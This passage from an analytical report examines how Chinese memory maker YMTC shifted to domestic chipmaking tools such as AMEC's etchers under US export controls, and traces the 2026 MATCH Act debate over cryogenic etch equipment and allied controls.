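YMTC's other technique, Xtacking, bonds a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits, as Samsung now does for V10. The circuits no longer take up room beside the cells, so each square millimeter stores more data, and YMTC can make each wafer with the process that suits it. Bonding lets YMTC compete on density with fewer layers, though it doesn't make a channel hole easier to etch. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* described YMTC's earlier 232-layer chip, which used the third version of Xtacking, as the densest memory anyone had produced. Analysts told Reuters that the fourth version was on par with products from leaders such as Samsung.

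### From a shorter chip to a fourth factory

The first sign of how Chinese tools performed at YMTC, in 2024, was discouraging. TechInsights took apart a solid-state drive sold under YMTC's ZhiTai brand and found the first chip made with Xtacking 4.0, which had about 70 fewer layers than the 232-layer chip before it. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools*, relaying Bloomberg and TechInsights, attributed the drop to lower yields from Chinese equipment. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech were taking over more of the production flow, but YMTC still relied on Lam and on ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, for key tools.

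YMTC told Bloomberg that the layer count was unrelated to the yield of any particular equipment. A teardown can show how many layers a chip has but not which machine etched them, so the link between the layer count and Chinese tools rests on TechInsights' judgment and other reporting. YMTC was mass-producing the 294-layer chip within months. Either it solved the yield problem quickly, or it made the taller chip mainly with its older Western machines. The low share of Chinese tools in its first two factories suggests the second.

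YMTC next planned a trial line that would use only Chinese tools, due to start in the second half of 2025. The line was meant to test the tools rather than make chips in volume, and Tom's Hardware called yield a major concern. That October, DigiTimes reported that YMTC's third factory would also aim for 100% Chinese equipment, according to a summary reposted by NewMaxx (2025) in *China’s YMTC aims for fully local chip production, but can it deliver?*. By April 2026, with installation under way, Reuters put the Chinese share of the factory's equipment at just over 50%.

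In November 2026 YMTC was planning a fourth factory with at least 60% Chinese equipment and possibly 70%, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026). It is meant to make chips with more than 300 layers, mainly for data centers and AI. Construction is due to start in 2027, and YMTC had not yet placed formal orders. These plans are the best public clue to how the trial line went. If the line had shown that all-Chinese equipment could make advanced NAND at a good yield, YMTC would have had little reason to reserve 30 to 40% of its next factory's equipment for foreign tools.

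Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that 45% of YMTC's equipment was Chinese, but 임 puts the share at about 20% for the only two factories then in operation. Either the two estimates measure different things, such as recent purchases versus installed machines, or one of them is wrong.

A high share of Chinese equipment also partly reflects compliance with an unwritten rule. Chinese authorities have told applicants for new plants that at least half their equipment must be Chinese, with waivers for advanced lines where no domestic tool exists. YMTC would have had to meet this requirement in its third factory even if it preferred foreign machines. New factories are also easier to equip with Chinese tools, as 임 points out, because engineers can design around them from the start.

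### Who etches the channel holes

Chinese suppliers already provide much of YMTC's equipment for cleaning and polishing wafers. Jornal 24 Horas gives lithography and inspection as examples of steps for which YMTC still depends on foreign suppliers. It does not say whether etch is another.

Reuters' sources said that the Chinese tools in the third factory include critical ones for stacking layers vertically. These could be etchers, but they could equally be the machines that deposit the films. Tom's Hardware presents AMEC as China's supplier of channel-hole etchers, but its evidence is the HD-RIE, a machine designed for contact holes. It also reports that Naura supplies etchers for chips with more than 300 layers, without specifying which holes they cut.

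Lam was the only supplier of channel-hole etchers until 2025, and since 2022 it has needed a license to sell them to YMTC, and BIS would normally refuse one. The etchers in YMTC's third factory must therefore be Chinese machines, Lam machines that YMTC stockpiled or bought secondhand, or some of Tokyo Electron's first channel-hole etchers. Chinese machines are the most plausible choice for a plant meant to process 100,000 wafers a month, since the other supplies are small or uncertain. In the first two factories, Lam's machines probably still etch most of the channel holes.

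A factory could reach 70% Chinese equipment while buying all its channel-hole etchers abroad, because they are only one of many kinds of tool it uses. That share therefore would not prove that YMTC had replaced Lam at this step. The third factory will also make DRAM, which has no channel holes, so much of the Chinese equipment there may not be used for NAND. Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC has assigned half the plant to DRAM, though Reuters' sources said that the split was still undecided.

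### What else lifted YMTC

A worldwide NAND shortage did much to improve YMTC's finances. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than 20 billion yuan ($2.97 billion), double that of a year earlier, while its shipments in the second quarter were up only 22% on a year earlier. Although the figures cover different quarters, the gap suggests that higher prices added more revenue than higher output did. TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to rise another 10 to 15% in the third quarter. In such a market, a chipmaker can sell almost anything it makes, including chips from a line with poor yield.

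The shortage helped every producer, so it is a weaker explanation for YMTC's market share than the company's willingness to expand in bad times. YMTC kept adding capacity in 2025 while its rivals cut production and investment because of weak demand, so it had more to sell when demand returned. Backing from local government and the large state chip funds makes it easier for the company to invest through a slump. Its third factory alone has registered capital of 20.72 billion yuan.

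YMTC's share of the Chinese market also rose, from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy Omdia. Samsung and SK hynix make NAND in China too, but they need annual permission from the US government to import American tools. The controls therefore burden YMTC's competitors in its largest market, though much less than they burden YMTC.

### AMEC's limits and the Korean tests

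AMEC (中微公司) has grown fast, but it is still much smaller than Lam in high-aspect-ratio (HAR) etching. By June 2026 it had more than 8,800 chambers of all kinds in production, according to its *2026 年半年度业绩预告的自愿性披露公告* (2026). Lam had more than 7,500 for HAR etching alone two years earlier. AMEC spends about 30% of its revenue on research and development, and says it now needs two years or less to develop a machine that once took three to five. In the same filing, AMEC forecast that first-half profit would roughly quadruple, but about 2 billion of the expected 2.7 to 2.9 billion yuan came from gains on investments, not from selling tools.

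AMEC's machines also depend on parts from other companies. AMEC says it has stable, long-term relationships with many suppliers around the world, but doesn't say how much it buys abroad. US restrictions on parts for Chinese toolmakers make that dependence a risk. YMTC is trying to build up local suppliers, and 17 companies signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan near its factories in August 2026 (DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026)).

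Competition within China could squeeze AMEC's prices. Naura sells a rival dielectric etcher, the Accura LX. TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) relayed a claim that it was a strong contender. AMEC's gross margin slipped from 41.1% in 2024 to 39.2% in 2025. A price war could explain the drop, but so could the cost of introducing new products. In the first half of 2026, each extra yuan of revenue brought in about 0.39 yuan of gross profit, so the margin was no longer falling noticeably.

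Samsung and SK hynix could provide the best outside check on the quality of AMEC's tools. Both were evaluating them for their Chinese plants in August 2026, in case Washington tightened the rules on American equipment, according to TechNode's *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly evaluate Chinese AMEC tools for China fabs* (2026). Neither had confirmed an order, and the tools had not necessarily passed qualification. The report does not specify whether they were HAR etchers. Both companies can run AMEC's machines beside Lam's on the same product, while YMTC can make that comparison only with its aging stock of Lam machines. An order from either would be stronger evidence of quality than one from YMTC, which has few alternatives.

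### Did the controls speed up substitution?

One view is that Washington created a market for AMEC by shutting Lam out. Securities analysts 周 and 李 (2026) argue that foreign sanctions strengthen the case for self-reliance and have sped up the replacement of imported tools. YMTC's behavior supports this argument. It worked more closely with AMEC after the Entity List decision, according to Reuters, and the Chinese share of its equipment rises from about 20% in its old factories to more than 50% in the new one.

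AMEC's sales figures give less support to the idea that the October 2022 rule created the market, because growth did not jump afterward. According to 吴, AMEC's etch revenue grew from 1.29 billion yuan in 2020 to 2 billion in 2021 (55%), 3.15 billion in 2022 (58%) and 4.7 billion in 2023 (49%). Figures from 杨 and colleagues imply growth of another 55% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. However, such a pace gets harder to sustain as a company grows, so the controls may have kept growth from slowing.

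National figures show no obvious jump either. 周 and 李 estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chip equipment rose from 13% in 2017 to 20% in 2024, about one percentage point a year, and expected 22% for 2025. Blacklisting also does not reliably produce a high Chinese share. Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimates put the share at only 18 to 22% at two plants run by SMIC, a logic chipmaker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2020. That is less than half YMTC's figure. Chinese toolmakers are strong in etch and deposition, which NAND relies on more than logic does, but weak in advanced lithography, which NAND needs less.

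The opposing view is that the controls delayed YMTC by years. In 2022 it roughly matched the leaders in layer count. By late 2026 SK hynix and Samsung were both making chips with more than 300 layers, while YMTC was still developing its first. YMTC also lost its chance to supply Apple, and its orders from Naura were canceled, so the controls at first hurt a Chinese toolmaker. But YMTC's bonding partly makes up for having fewer layers, and its market share has nearly tripled. The controls seem to have set it back one generation of chips rather than shut it out permanently.

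Both views can be right, because the export controls could have slowed YMTC while helping AMEC. The case that they slowed YMTC is somewhat stronger than the case that they created AMEC's market, which was already growing fast. Their larger effect on AMEC was probably to get its machines into YMTC's hardest etch steps sooner, since YMTC would have had little reason to risk its yield on a newcomer if it could still buy from Lam.

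YMTC's purchasing records would help show whether the controls caused its switch to AMEC. If AMEC was winning deep-etch orders there before October 2022, substitution was under way without the controls. The controls were a major cause if those orders began only after Lam left. Comparing yield and etch time for the same chip on Lam's and AMEC's machines would show how much YMTC gave up by switching. YMTC may disclose some of this information if it goes public, and it completed an early step toward a listing in August 2026. Falling NAND prices will provide another test when the shortage ends, because a factory with slow etchers and low yields will then find it much harder to make money.

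## The 2026 dispute over cryogenic etch tools and the MATCH Act

A US ban on Lam's etchers is much less effective if the buyer can get a similar machine from Tokyo Electron. In 2022 this hardly mattered for channel holes, because Tokyo Electron sold no machines for them. By 2026 its first cryogenic channel-hole etcher was due on the market, and US law generally did not stop the company from shipping one from Japan to a Chinese plant. Blocking such sales required either Japanese restrictions or an extension of US law to machines built in Japan.

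### Two suppliers under two governments

Japan has its own export controls, which since July 2023 have required a license to send China any of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including certain etchers. The list defines machines by their technical features, so it does not cover etchers that lack them. The Japanese government decides whether to license exports of etchers that have them.

In December 2024 BIS created a foreign direct product rule that extended US controls to listed chipmaking tools made abroad with US technology and bound for China. The listed tools include etchers that meet the criteria in entry 3B001.c of the US control list. However, BIS exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands and left those governments to apply their own rules. An etcher that Tokyo Electron shipped from Japan therefore stayed outside the new rule. In 2026 TrendForce still described the United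 States, the Netherlands and Japan as each running its own equipment list and licensing.

Since October 2022, Lam has also needed a US license to service tools in an advanced Chinese plant, while Tokyo Electron's Japanese engineers generally have not. A supplier that can still send engineers has an advantage when the plant buys its next machine. Foreign rivals could also compete for some of the Chinese business that Lam lost to the 2022 restrictions.

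Lithography raises the same problem. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues that US and allied companies are speeding up China's work on its own lithography machines by continuing to service equipment there. He thinks the US could respond under existing rules.

### The April draft

Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, wrote that the Trump administration had held back from updating its export controls and had loosened curbs on advanced chips. In Congress, by contrast, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on April 2, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026), the bill was meant to subject ASML and Tokyo Electron to the tougher curbs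 their American competitors already faced.

An early draft of the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would have barred some machines from all of China, including all cryogenic etch equipment, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". (Overlay is how accurately a lithography machine lines up one pattern with another.) The draft did not define "cryogenic", which the industry uses loosely, so the ban could have covered machines much less capable than those used for channel holes.

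The draft would also have barred sales of almost any chipmaking item to certain companies' plants. It covered YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and the logic chipmaker SMIC by referring to an earlier defense law, and it named Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong directly. It also covered every Chinese producer of chipmaking equipment, which would include AMEC.

Allied governments would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they did not, the United States would have had to impose its own controls on their companies. Under the draft, officials could do this by claiming jurisdiction over any foreign machine that contained any amount of controlled US content, or a chip made with US technology or equipment. That would cover nearly all modern etchers. Officials could also restrict the use of American parts, which would prevent Tokyo Electron from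 putting them in etchers bound for YMTC.

The countrywide ban exempted existing plants in China owned by companies based elsewhere. Samsung and SK hynix could therefore have kept equipping their NAND plants there, though they would still have needed the permission already required for American tools.

### What the revision changed

Later in April, Baumgartner offered a narrower version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It dropped the separate ban on cryogenic etchers but kept the limits on YMTC and the other companies.

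| Provision | Early April draft | Substitute of April 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic etchers, countrywide | All | Those on the US control list, or that officials identify as chokepoint tools |
| Tools in entries 3B001 and 3B002, countrywide | Covered unless officials exempted them | Always covered |
| Sales to YMTC | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing of tools at YMTC | Policy of denial | License required |
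| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

The substitute was stricter than the draft in one respect, because officials could no longer exempt tools in entries 3B001 and 3B002. An unlisted cryogenic etcher could also come back under control, because officials would have to identify each year the tools that no country of concern makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. If officials judged that AMEC's new low-temperature etcher had reached that standard, they could no longer use this test to restrict unlisted etchers from Lam and Tokyo Electron.

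Officials would also have to consider controls on parts. The bill's examples include electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, and the generators and matching networks that deliver radio-frequency power to a plasma, all of which are used in etchers. Since the bill covers the plants of every Chinese toolmaker, it could hurt AMEC's production while removing AMEC's foreign competitors from YMTC.

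On servicing, the substitute refers to an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to service an item that they know reached its user in violation of US export rules. The bill would have officials clarify how this rule applies to foreign companies. The bill's definition of servicing includes remote diagnosis, training and process adjustments, so it would cover help with etch recipes as well as repairs.

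The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22 by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50, after amending the substitute further.

### Did dropping the etch ban matter?

Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the change "somewhat cosmetic" because Chinese chipmakers could not legally obtain these tools anyway. The article based this on the US license requirement for tools used to make advanced logic chips. But that requirement depends on what a plant makes, and the article acknowledged that Chinese companies may have been able to buy such tools for older plants. It also described cryogenic etchers as machines for cutting silicon, although those used for channel holes cut oxide and nitride films.

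The claim is correct for Lam's sales to YMTC, which the October 2022 rule and the Entity List already blocked in practice. Removing the countrywide ban did not allow those sales again, and the revised bill would still block them.

Lam could still sell an etcher to other Chinese plants making older chips if the machine was not on the control list and the buyer was not on the Entity List. The early draft would have stopped that sale if the etcher was cryogenic. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, stated that the ban was meant to cover tools for both advanced and legacy chips. The revised bill would allow the sale unless officials later identified the etcher as a chokepoint tool.

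These sales may not be worth much, since older chips seldom need the deepest holes. Diversion is the greater concern. Senator Pete Ricketts, the Republican sponsor of the Senate version, argued that China easily gets around restrictions on particular companies by using front companies. A countrywide ban is easier to enforce because officials do not have to identify the real buyer.

The claim is weakest for Tokyo Electron, because the US rules behind the claim generally did not cover machines shipped from Japan. Any sale to YMTC depended on Japanese law, and the revised bill would still block such sales, though more slowly than the early draft. The revision would help Tokyo Electron more with sales to other Chinese plants, which could still buy unlisted cryogenic etchers.

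The wording of the early draft also suggests that the ban on cryogenic etchers would have had a practical effect. The draft already covered listed tools unless officials exempted them, so a separate line for cryogenic etchers was useful only if some of them were unlisted or if the sponsors did not trust officials to keep controlling them. Dropping that line therefore preserved some business for Lam and Tokyo Electron at older Chinese plants but did almost nothing to help YMTC. The amount of business preserved depends on how many cryogenic etchers fall outside entry 3B001.c.

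### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that US controls have cost American companies business that went to companies in allied countries. Ricketts said that the current arrangement "puts American companies last". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that endorsed the bill, complained that foreign suppliers could "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". He said the act would "turn a theoretical chokepoint into a real one". His description fits the etch market well, because one government's ban is much weaker when a supplier in another country can still sell.

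Supporters also make a security argument, mostly about AI chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said of the restricted machines, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips". YMTC plans to keep using some foreign tools in its fourth factory, which gives his claim some support in the case of NAND. But the sponsors say less about why memory chips should be treated the same as AI processors.

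Micron, which competes with YMTC and CXMT, lobbied for the act, according to a Reuters report relayed in Newsquawk's *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales* (2026). A chipmaker could gain from limits on its rivals' equipment even if the toolmakers lost sales, though this does not undermine the argument for treating toolmakers equally.

Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, endorsed the bill because it seeks to work with allies before imposing controls on them. The revised version puts more emphasis on diplomacy by giving allies more time. It also states that the act does not direct officials to adopt controls that apply only to American companies, which addresses Lam's main complaint.

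### The toolmakers' and allies' case

Toolmakers object that the restrictions would reduce their exports and sales, Freifeld reported. The best public figures are for the Dutch company ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026.

ASML also argues that cutting China off would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on DigiTimes. AMEC's history partly supports this, since YMTC worked more closely with AMEC after losing access to Lam. The MATCH Act would give YMTC another reason to work with AMEC by threatening its supply from Tokyo Electron. The limits on parts are meant to counter that effect, and their success would depend on how many of AMEC's parts China can make itself.

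The Dutch government holds that each country should set its own export controls, and it rejects the act's reach over Dutch companies. Members of the Dutch parliament backed that position in November, and some called for European measures to protect the industry. The same objection would apply in Japan, since the act would let Washington overrule a Japanese decision to license an etcher.

Opponents and supporters both treat servicing as a major issue. According to TrendForce, the Chinese outlet ICSmart said that limits on maintenance could hurt more than a ban on new tools because they threaten machines already in use. That may overstate the harm, since YMTC's first two factories were still running near full capacity more than three years after Lam withdrew its engineers. Losing Tokyo Electron's support as well could still cause trouble, especially for a new cryogenic etcher whose recipes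 YMTC had not yet mastered.

### Into the defense bill

The sponsors next tried to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner filed the text as the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). This version kept the 240-day deadline and the license requirement for servicing but still had no separate ban on cryogenic etchers. It also required officials to consult allies when choosing which tools to control. In July China denounced the effort to add the MATCH Act and two other export control measures to the defense bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

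On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that his approval was the last one needed because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. As of December 4, Congress had not released the final bill, and the MATCH Act was not law. Congressional leaders had removed another chip export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's defense package after Nvidia lobbied against it.

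Two points that matter for etch were unsettled, the deadline for allies and the countrywide ban on cryogenic etchers. Faisal gave the deadline as 150 days, as in the early draft, although the June text allowed 240. The ban could return because the office of Sen. Andy Kim, the Democratic sponsor of the Senate version, had listed it among that version's key provisions. Faisal reported that negotiators had softened the limits on servicing, so that companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban.
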